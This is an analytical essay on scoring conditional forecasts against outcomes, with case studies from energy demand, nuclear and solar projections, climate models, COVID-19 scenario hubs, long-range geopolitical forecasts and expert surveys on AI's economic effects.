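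The utilities took about eight years to make a correction they could have made in two or three. One reason is that the early evidence was ambiguous. Sales stagnated in 1974 and 1975 but rose by about 6% in 1976, so planners could easily blame the recession and expect the old trend to return. People also respond to higher prices slowly, as they replace refrigerators, furnaces and factory equipment, so the first few years of data would have shown only a small part of the eventual response.

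Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) suggest another reason. They examined about 1,200 revisions that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982, and concluded that forecasters absorb news slowly and dislike large, sudden changes, which make them look inconsistent. Utilities had an extra motive to avoid such changes, because a big cut in their forecasts would have made the power plants they were building look like a mistake.

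The utilities' revisions also show why the constant α matters in Nordhaus's equation. They cut the growth rate by roughly half a percentage point every year. When revisions are all about the same size, the equation attributes them to α, and β can come out near zero. Someone who looked only at β would pass a series of forecasts that had fallen every year. (Strictly, the test also requires a fixed target date, and the utilities' ten-year window moved forward with each edition.)

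### Nuclear capacity for the year 2000

Errors in forecasts of electricity demand carried over into forecasts of nuclear power, because planners first estimated total demand and then assigned reactors a share of it. In 1975 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that the non-communist countries would have about 2,000 to 2,500 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. Their 1977 estimate was about 1,000 to 1,900 GW. The estimate in an international study of nuclear fuel completed in 1980 was 850 to 1,200 GW. Those countries actually had about 300 GW in 2000, so even the low end of the 1980 range was nearly three times the actual capacity.

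Forecasters had also assumed that utilities would keep building reactors quickly and that experience would make them cheaper. In the United States, construction times rose from around six years for reactors begun in the 1960s to ten years or more for many begun in the 1970s. Utilities paid interest on their loans throughout construction, at rates that rose sharply. They eventually cancelled every American reactor they had ordered after 1973.

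*Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that models fail most often because of events outside their initial assumptions, and calls the usual reference case a "no-surprise scenario". The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was such an event. But the middle of the official range had already fallen by about a third between 1975 and 1977, so the accident can't be the main explanation. Weak demand and long construction times weren't surprises either, since forecasters could measure both while they were still publishing figures several times too high.

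Reactor orders made forecasts of nuclear capacity look firmer than they were. A reactor ordered in 1973 might not open until 1983, and analysts could count it as future capacity as long as the utility hadn't cancelled it. (Forecasters of data-centre electricity use have the same difficulty with announced sites.) The two agencies that produced the estimates were also supposed to promote nuclear power, which probably made it harder for them to lower their forecasts.

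### Solar power

For most of the period, the central scenario in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* has assumed that governments carry out the policies they have adopted or announced. The agency used to call it the New Policies Scenario and now calls it the Stated Policies Scenario.

| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | More than 700 GW |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | Passed in January 2015 |
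| 2015 | 1,066 GW in total by 2040 | Passed in 2022 |
| 2016 | About 1,400 GW in total by 2040 | Passed in 2023 |
| 2018 | 90 GW added per year by 2035 | 634 GW added in 2025 |
| 2025 | About 540 GW added per year by 2035 | Not yet known |
| 2026 | About 600 GW added per year to 2040 | Not yet known |

The projection from 2000 appears in a critical account republished by Energy Bulletin, and the one from 2010 in pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* compares the 2015 and 2016 editions. The IEA raised its forecast of average solar growth from 34.4 to 47.3 GW a year, and the 2040 total in the table follows from that rate. Although the increase was large in percentage terms, the new rate was still no higher than actual growth at the time.

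The IEA went further in its 2018 edition, projecting that yearly solar additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). DW reports an estimate that the industry installed 98.9 GW in 2017. By 2025, the IEA's forecast for 2035 was six times as high, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data but kept the trend flat from there on. Most of its revisions therefore recorded growth that had already happened and left its conditional model unchanged.

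The IEA's cost figures were also out of date. The Energy Watch Group, a German-led campaign group, complained in 2015 that solar had already reached the costs the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040 (pv magazine, *IEA renewables forecast inadequately low, includes serious errors, says NGO*, 2015). According to an article in PES, an energy trade magazine, the agency's 2012 costs of 23 to 24 cents per kilowatt-hour in Europe and the United States were two to three times market prices. The article also cited American contracts at under 6 cents, but tax credits lowered those prices, so comparing them with the IEA's figures exaggerates the error.

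### Whether "not a prediction" explains the miss

The IEA replies to its critics that its scenarios show where a set of policies would lead. In the 2025 edition it wrote that its Current Policies Scenario, which assumes even less new policy than the central one, "is not a forecast or a prediction". The data scientist Hannah Ritchie quoted this passage (reprinted in thinc.blog's *The Uncertainty Principle*, 2025) in objecting to newspapers that had reported the scenario as the IEA's view of the future. She was right to object, and the agency is not to blame when readers ignore the policies a scenario assumes.

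But the reply only covers the part of a miss caused by policy changes. If solar grew faster than the IEA projected because panels became cheaper under the policies it had assumed, the conditional forecast itself was wrong.

The IEA's shorter-range outlooks, which it does present as forecasts, had the same fault. According to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*, the IEA counted 153 GW of new renewable capacity in 2015 and forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Additions in 2018 were about 180 GW. Policy changes are a weaker explanation for this error, because governments can change only so much policy in three years and the IEA can anticipate those changes in a forecast.

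In its 2020 outlook, the IEA revised its assumptions about the cost of borrowing to build wind and solar plants. This change alone significantly raised its projections, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*. Borrowing costs depend partly on policy, since a guaranteed price makes a project safer for lenders. Many of those guarantees had existed for years, so the earlier editions had underestimated what existing policies could do.

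If the IEA's model was sound and weak policy assumptions caused the miss, its most ambitious scenario, which assumes very strong policies, should have come out well above actual solar additions. In the 2022 edition's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, yearly solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040, according to a pv magazine article by researchers at LUT University in Finland, who advocate a fully renewable energy system. The world added 593 GW in 2024, with policies nowhere near strong enough for net zero. The comparison is imperfect because a net-zero scenario also relies on other technologies and on saving energy, but it is hard to explain by policy alone how actual additions got so close to that peak 16 years early.

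China is the most important case, since it accounted for almost half of the growth in world additions between 2018 and 2024. Its central government stopped subsidising most new solar plants in 2021, but its additions still rose from about 44 GW in 2018 to about 277 GW in 2024. China continued to support solar through other policies adopted in those years, including a pledge of carbon neutrality and large targets for wind and solar, and cheap panels made those targets affordable.

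The defence is stronger for the oldest projections. Germany's law guaranteeing solar owners a high price took effect in 2000 and China introduced a national version in 2011, so an analyst who held policy fixed in 2000 would have missed both. The effects of policy and cost are also hard to separate, because subsidies created demand, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply, and the lower prices created more demand. No exact percentage is credible unless someone reruns the old models with the old policies and the actual costs. In my reading of the evidence, costs and growth explain more of the miss than new policies do for the editions since about 2015, but this would be easy to overstate for 2000.

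Even so, some of the boom was hard to foresee. BloombergNEF, a research firm whose customers pay for accuracy, makes forecasts rather than policy scenarios, and it still underestimated solar growth. In 2019 it expected 124 to 157 GW of new solar for 2021, and it later raised this to 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

### Scoring projections anyway

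The reference case in the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Annual Energy Outlook* is similarly conditional. It generally assumes that current laws stay in place, and the EIA says that its projections are not predictions. But the EIA also regularly publishes a retrospective review that compares past reference cases with what happened, and reports the size of the errors and how often each projection was too high. Readers can therefore see a persistent bias without reconstructing it from old reports.

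A review of this kind has to check the components of a forecast as well as the total. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* examined American government forecasts from 1982 to 2003 and found that small errors in total energy consumption hid much larger errors for homes, businesses, industry and transport that cancelled each other out. The LUT researchers found a similar pattern in the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022. The projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of solar power were far too low, which made the outlooks a poor guide for someone building a solar factory.

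### The latest solar outlook

The pattern of upward revisions has recently become less reliable. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth for 2025 to 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, because of policy changes in the United States and China. In February 2026 the IEA expected solar additions to rise that year and then dip slightly, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* (2026).

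Global solar additions probably fell in 2026. China connected 111 GW in the first nine months, 54% less than a year earlier, when developers were rushing to finish projects before a change in pricing rules. The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux estimates in *Predicting Solar* that the world will add about 515 GW in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025. Simply extending the trend would have given 772 GW. Policy can therefore have a large effect on a single year's additions, although some of the fall reflects projects that developers had brought forward into 2025.

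In its newest forecast, from November 2026, the IEA expects 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). That averages 600 GW a year, once again close to the current rate. If 515 GW is added in 2026, the other five years have to average 617 GW. In the *World Energy Outlook*, published later that month, the agency projected that solar panels would generate more electricity than coal by 2035 if governments follow through on their announced policies (Hindustan Times, *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, 2026).

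Adding a large margin to these figures, based on the past 20 years, would have improved almost any edition before 2025 but made the forecast for 2026 worse. Such a correction also assumes that the IEA has not learned from its own record, yet the agency's projection for 2035 is now more than six times what it was in 2018.

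## Judging a forecast whose assumption did not come true

Someone scoring a conditional forecast usually doesn't know what would have happened if the assumption had held. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) gives the example of an airline that projects its earnings for 2% and 5% growth in travel, but travel then grows by 3%. The airline made no projection for 3%, and it will never find out what it would have earned at 2% or 5%.

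### Splitting the miss

Howerton and Lessler, who study epidemics, write the observed miss as a sum of two parts:

projection − actual outcome = (projection − outcome under the assumed scenario) + (outcome under the assumed scenario − actual outcome)

The first bracket is the model error and the second is the scenario deviation. Nobody observes the "outcome under the assumed scenario", so an evaluator has to estimate it.

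Suppose a forecaster assumes that utilities will connect new data centres to the grid within two years, and projects that a country will have 150 GW of data-centre capacity in ten years. Connections take three years, and the country ends up with 120 GW. If it would have had 135 GW with two-year connections, the 30 GW miss consists of 15 GW of model error (150 minus 135) and 15 GW of scenario deviation (135 minus 120).

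A second forecaster assumes that connections will take five years and projects 110 GW, only 10 GW below the actual total of 120 GW. But if five-year waits would have held the country to 100 GW, her model was 10 GW too high, and her scenario left out the 20 GW that shorter waits added. The model's error therefore offset half of the scenario's error.

Howerton and Lessler suggest also reporting a total error, which adds the two parts ignoring their signs. This total is 30 GW for both forecasters. Someone who looked only at the outcome would call the second forecaster three times as accurate, although her model was only slightly better.

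They argue that model error matters most, because people make decisions by comparing the modelled scenarios. That is true of a ministry deciding whether to speed up grid connections. But a utility that took 150 GW as a prediction and built for it has 30 GW too much capacity, whether the error came from the model or the assumption.

### Three ways to estimate the missing number

The simplest approach is to score only the scenarios that came close to reality and treat the remaining difference as unimportant. This works only if at least one scenario came close, and the evaluator has to decide how close is close enough. A loose standard counts some of the error from wrong assumptions as model error, while a strict one may leave nothing to score. Either way, the evaluator learns little about the scenarios that were far from reality, which may be the ones a planner worried about most.

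We can also rerun the model with the inputs that actually occurred. Suppose the first forecaster's model gives 125 GW when she enters three-year connections. That is only 5 GW above the actual 120 GW, even though the model's forecast for two-year connections was 15 GW too high. Her model overstates the effect of connection times, but a single rerun can't show this. Howerton and Lessler therefore rerun the model for many places with different conditions, fit a curve showing how the error varies with the condition, and use the curve to estimate the error at the value the scenario assumed.

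Rerunning the old model requires a working copy of it and a lot of variation between places. It also requires honesty, because the people rerunning it already know the right answer and may be tempted to adjust the model to match. Forecasters could reduce the temptation by publishing, along with the original projections, a simple formula that approximates their model's output for other inputs.

The remaining approach is to first estimate what would have happened under the assumed scenario, without rerunning the model. An evaluator could compare regions where connections took two years with regions where they took three, fit a statistical relationship, and use it to estimate the missing 135 GW. But regions with quick connections may also be the ones where developers most want to build, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of faster connections. Any such bias affects the score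 of every model judged against the estimate.

Howerton and Lessler tested all three approaches on simulated epidemics, where they could calculate outcomes that can't be observed in real life. They simulated an outbreak in each of 50 locations, with each location's actual vaccination rate chosen at random between 30% and 50%. They used imperfect models to project each outbreak's size if the rate were 30% and if it were 50%.

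Scoring the projections for the scenario nearest the actual vaccination rate gave biased results, even though the two rates differed by only five percentage points on average. Actual vaccination was always above 30%, which made outbreaks smaller than they would have been at 30%, so the models' projections for that scenario looked too high. For the 50% scenario, the projections looked too low.

Rerunning the models gave a spread of errors with no statistically significant difference from the true spread in 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario. Estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10 of 20. The estimates also required data on how fast the disease spread in each location. Without those data, the estimated range of errors was much too wide.

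Howerton and Lessler still recommend estimating the missing outcomes in most cases, mainly for practical reasons. Old models are hard to rerun honestly, and statisticians already have good methods for estimating causes and effects. Howerton and Lessler prefer reruns when the model captures something that a simple curve would miss, such as herd immunity. Ideally, they would use both approaches.

The simulation also tested the methods under favorable conditions, with exact and honest reruns, perfect measurements, and models with roughly the right structure. If the recommended method fails half the time under those conditions, evaluators of real forecasts should expect only a rough split between the two kinds of error.

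### Past climate projections

A climate projection combines assumptions about greenhouse gases with a model of how the climate responds to them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compares 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures, in most cases up to 2017.

They compared projected and actual warming, first over time and then per unit of *forcing*, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other drivers trap in the climate system. Warming is roughly proportional to forcing as long as forcing changes gradually, so the second comparison tests the model even if the assumed emissions were wrong.

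Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming over time, meaning that the 95% range for the difference included zero. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. This sounds like a vindication of the models, but their average skill score was 0.69 both times. (A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than assuming no change.) The average stayed the same because the correction helped some projections and hurt others:

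| Projection | Skill before correction | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Several models from the 1970s gave good temperature projections because two errors offset each other. They did not account for the time it takes to heat the oceans, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out methane and every other driver except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small.

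"Consistent" is also a fairly weak standard. Manabe's projection still counts as consistent after the correction, but the uncertainty range for its skill score runs from −0.11 to 0.94. Evaluators don't know exactly what the actual forcing was, and the more uncertain they are about it, the harder it is to show that a model was wrong.

The best-known projections in the set are by James Hansen, a NASA scientist who told the US Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun. He published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017.

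Warming in Scenario B was 54% faster than observed, and much of the excess arose because the scenario's forcing grew 27% faster than it did in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model seems to have warmed about a fifth too much per unit of forcing. Given the uncertainties, Hausfather and colleagues count this as consistent with observations.

RealClimate (2018), a blog written by climate scientists, attributes nearly all the excess forcing in Scenario B to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. RealClimate estimates that with the correct forcing, the model would have projected warming of 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade. That is 20–30% below Scenario B's 0.28°C and close to the observed 0.19 to 0.21°C.

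The match is slightly overstated. If the forcing was 20–30% too high, dividing the trend by 1.2 to 1.3 gives a corrected trend of 0.22 to 0.23°C. By that calculation, the difference between the scenario and actual forcing accounts for roughly 60–80% of the miss, and model error accounts for the rest. RealClimate itself notes that a somewhat less sensitive model would probably have done better.

The correction works for a scenario whose assumptions were moderately wrong, but it fails for one whose assumptions were far from what happened, such as Scenario C. Hansen used the same model for all three scenarios, so the corrected scores should be similar, but Scenario C's fell to 0.28. Its forcing stops growing after 2000 while the oceans are still warming in response to earlier forcing, so the warming per unit of added forcing looks too large.

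An evaluator who can choose among scenarios once the outcome is known can reach almost any verdict. According to RealClimate, the climate sceptic Pat Michaels told Congress that Hansen's predictions were wrong by 300%, using a graph from which he had removed the two lower scenarios. A defender who showed only the scenario closest to the observations would mislead people too, by making the forecast look better than it was.

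### COVID-19 scenarios

From 2021, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published projections, 12 to 52 weeks ahead, of national and state cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Each round had four scenarios, usually combining two levels of each of two assumptions, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant would spread. Four to nine teams ran their own models on the same scenarios.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated 14 rounds. They scored only the scenarios closest to reality, and dropped all weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant. That left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week. (Howerton and Lessler, who both worked on this evaluation, later advised against the method in most cases.)

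The scenario designers did fairly well on the assumptions they had thought of. The true value fell between their low and high levels for 14 of the 19 assumptions that the evaluators could check. But variants that no scenario had included made seven of the 14 rounds obsolete, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The hub cancelled another round before publication because of Omicron.

Later rounds included a hypothetical new variant, and none of those rounds became invalid. The change was sensible, but the evidence that it worked is weak. The evaluators had no data on how well later variants escaped immunity, so they counted every scenario's assumption about immune escape as plausible.

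Individual models were badly overconfident even in the weeks that counted. The typical model's 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases only about 40% of the time. For the hub's combined projection, or *ensemble*, the figure was 79%. The ensemble averaged the probabilities from the different teams after dropping the most extreme ones, so when teams disagreed about the size of a wave, its range covered most of their views. It ranked among the top three performers for 39 of 42 combinations of round and outcome, more often than any single model.

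The ensemble's errors were also 39% to 58% smaller than those from simply assuming that cases, admissions and deaths would stay at their current level. The ensemble did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which had the advantage of much newer data. When numbers were rising, its median projection showed a rise only 24% of the time.

If the models had been good and the evaluators had correctly identified the scenarios closest to reality, those scenarios should have scored best. This happened in only 24 of 42 cases. In the other 18, the ensemble did at least as well with assumptions further from the truth, which suggests that errors were offsetting each other there too.

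The projections for the Delta wave in 2021 were the worst, even though the scenarios included a realistic range for how easily Delta spread. Howerton and colleagues suspect several causes, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and people who became less careful when cases were low. Such causes count as scenario deviation if the forecasters had listed an assumption about them, and as model error otherwise. If forecasters decide what counts as an assumption only after seeing the result, they can always blame the scenario. Howerton and Lessler therefore recommend writing the evaluation plan when designing the scenarios.

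The Omicron projections were much better over three months, and they beat the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. The hub did best in this round, when the designers already had early data from South Africa, where the wave came first, and conditions varied less than usual across the United States.

### What capability forecasters lack

The COVID-19 evaluators had new results from 50 states every week, but a forecaster of Soviet missile forces has only one country's history to check against. US intelligence had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM in large numbers. It never did, and neither did any similar country, so nobody can say how many launchers that policy would have produced. AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress whose authors have since graded some of its predictions, can also be compared with only one history.

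Old capability models are often impossible to rerun. Climate researchers could recalculate the forcing in a paper from 1970 because it gave the carbon dioxide concentrations. But the June 1961 US forecast of Soviet launchers included no calculation for its most important number. Outsiders who want to separate policy from cost in old solar projections have the same difficulty.

Climate researchers can also rely on physics for a fairly stable relationship between cause and effect. Forecasters have nothing similar for predicting how ten times more computing power will affect an AI system, and better algorithms can change that effect within a year.

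A forecast whose assumption did not come true is easier to judge for some kinds of infrastructure, because American states differ in how quickly utilities connect data centres, and a forecast of electricity use may be a spreadsheet that anyone can run again. Forecasters can make this judgement easier by stating each assumption as something measurable. For example, if they assume that the computing power used to train the largest models grows fourfold each year, rather than assuming "rapid AI progress", people can check how close the world came to the assumption.

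### The record of forecasts ten or more years ahead

Even without the problem of failed assumptions, researchers know little about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

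Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without defining reliable. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could tell whether someone who was right half the time had been overconfident. The forecasts usually lacked a simple baseline, such as an extended trend, to show whether the questions were hard. Most exercises had no plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy.

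Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it also had problems. It treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978, a forecaster expected 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be employed in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

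He had more hope for the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected some 25-year forecasts that would come due by 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

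Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, experts scored 0.05 and non-experts 0.08. A forecaster who always gave the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance, would have scored 0.10. On average, experts gave a probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't.

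On borders, subject experts and non-experts both scored 0.15 over 25 years, slightly better than the 0.17 they would have scored by always forecasting the actual frequency.

This is evidence, though not much, that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear experts, and their advantage in spotting new nuclear powers depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from such a "wobbly" base. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and the growth of a new technology is much harder to forecast.

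These forecasts were also not conditional on a scenario, but Tetlock and colleagues describe how a conditional forecast might work, using two imaginary forecasters in 1997. One gives North Korea a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the weapons if it does. Both arrive at an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007.

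North Korea survived and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the two forecasters' overall forecasts get the same poor Brier score of 0.67. Scored separately, the first forecaster gets 0.64 on survival and an excellent 0.01 on weapons given survival, while the second gets 0.01 on survival and 0.64 on weapons given survival. An evaluator can see this difference only if both forecasters wrote down the two parts in advance. If North Korea had collapsed, the evaluator could have scored their forecasts of survival but could not have directly tested their forecasts of weapons given survival.

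## Expert panels asked to forecast under AI scenarios

Forecasters rarely write down both how likely they think a scenario is and what they expect if it happens. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups of people how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and how the US economy would do in each case.

The respondents were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished the survey, so their views may not be typical of their professions.

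### The three scenarios

In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant at the end of 2030. It can do about half the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days. An ability counts even if regulation or habit keeps people from using it, as long as AI can do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

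Respondents imagined a panel of experts looking back at the end of 2030, and gave each scenario a probability of being the panel's most common choice for the best match. Barring a tie, exactly one scenario will be the most common choice, so the probabilities can add up to 100%, as the total-probability formula requires. The drawback is that each scenario covers a very wide range of futures. A complete halt in AI progress would count as slow, and superintelligence would count as rapid.

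The economists gave these median forecasts:

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| AI's share of US electricity, 2030 | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
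| AI's share of US electricity, 2050 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 8.0% |

Even under rapid progress, the economists expected only outcomes with historical parallels. The United States last had a ten-year period with growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The economists' most common explanation for their forecasts was that businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. AI experts (the company employees and policy researchers together) expected faster growth, at 5.3% a year in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

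The forecasts and the scenarios cover different dates. The first growth forecast covers the five years up to the *beginning* of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030, so rapid AI progress can raise that forecast only through systems that exist before 2030. The 2050 forecasts extend twenty years past the scenarios, which don't describe what happens to AI after 2030.

Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one and estimate that AI accounts for about 60% of the fall in labour force participation by 2050 under rapid progress, or roughly 10 million jobs. They warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate AI's effect.

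### Whether the answers add up

Multiplying each group's average weights by its median forecasts gives the unconditional growth forecast that its other answers imply:

| Group | Weights: slow / moderate / rapid | 2025–2029, stated | 2025–2029, implied | 2045–2049, stated | 2045–2049, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6 / 47.4 / 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| AI experts | 38.1 / 45.9 / 16.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
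| Superforecasters | 45.0 / 42.4 / 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Public | 40.8 / 41.0 / 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

The economists' and superforecasters' stated growth forecasts almost exactly match those implied by their other answers. The AI experts' answers imply 3.7% growth in the late 2040s, but they stated 3.0%. This gap could arise without a mistake, because the researchers asked for medians, and medians don't average the way means do. Someone who gives a 60% chance to growth of 2% and a 40% chance to growth of 8% has a median of 2% and a mean of 4.4%. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more under rapid progress, which makes such a gap likely.

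Karger and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that respondents anchored their unconditional forecasts too heavily on the historical data displayed prominently on the survey page. The AI experts' unconditional forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was 59.7%, the same as their forecast for the slow scenario, even though they gave the other two scenarios a combined weight of 62%.

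The researchers also checked each person's answers for consistency, but one of their tests was very lenient. They questioned an unconditional forecast only if it differed from the implied one by more than five times the unconditional forecast, so a stated 2.5% would pass even if the person's other answers implied 14%. Most of the screening came from a stricter rule. The researchers dropped a person's forecasts for an outcome if their unconditional forecast fell outside the range of their three conditional ones and they didn't correct it. For growth to 2030, this left 66 of the 69 economists but only 295 of the 401 members of the public, whom the researchers had not asked to reconsider.

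Some of the remaining answers failed a subtler test. A person who thinks rapid progress is fairly likely, and would make growth very uncertain, can't also be nearly sure about growth overall. When the researchers worked out what each person's answers implied for the other two scenarios, some people would have needed a negative variance, which is impossible. They removed between 6% and 16% of the economists' answers for this reason, depending on the question, and between 22% and 42% of the public's. (Some of these may reflect the curves the researchers fitted and not the beliefs themselves.)

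### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

Someone who expects 2% growth and someone who expects 5% might disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what capable AI will do to the economy. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | s)] + Var(E[y | s])

The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. The researchers then divided each term into the uncertainty that individual forecasters reported and the disagreement between forecasters. For the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the shares of the total variance were:

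| | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The 16.1% reflects disagreement about the effects of AI, and the 0.3% reflects disagreement about the speed of progress. For labour force participation in 2050, the corresponding figures are 39.7% and 0.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

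A rough hand calculation reproduces the result. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between about 7% and 20%. They expected it to add about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point difference in probability changes the unconditional forecast by only about 0.13 points. But the middle half of their growth forecasts under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

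So the finding depends on the economists' view that rapid AI would have modest effects. If they had expected it to add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about the weights would have moved their forecasts by 1.3 points. The survey may also have missed the people with the most extreme expectations, such as those at the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027.

The decomposition also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. The researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. Two economists who disagree only about whether slow or moderate progress is more likely therefore appear to disagree about AI's economic effects. This probably matters little, since the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points of growth. The problem is more serious for the 2050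 forecasts, because two people may agree about AI in 2030 but disagree completely about AI in 2045, and the decomposition would count that as disagreement about the economy too.

### Forecasts given hypothetical test results

In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how their forecasts would change if AI systems achieved certain results in AI research by 2027.

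The main outcome was a threefold acceleration of AI progress, measured by growth in *effective compute*. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms are twice as efficient, its effective compute is four times as high. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

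The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups then assumed that AI systems would do better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Both groups thought that AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be much less informative, because many of them already expected it.

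METR concludes that success on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. These medians support that conclusion, but only the superforecasters would change their minds. It is strange that the experts would learn so little from watching AI do the kind of work that is supposed to cause the acceleration. Perhaps they were already almost certain it would succeed. The medians may also be noisy because the sample is so small.

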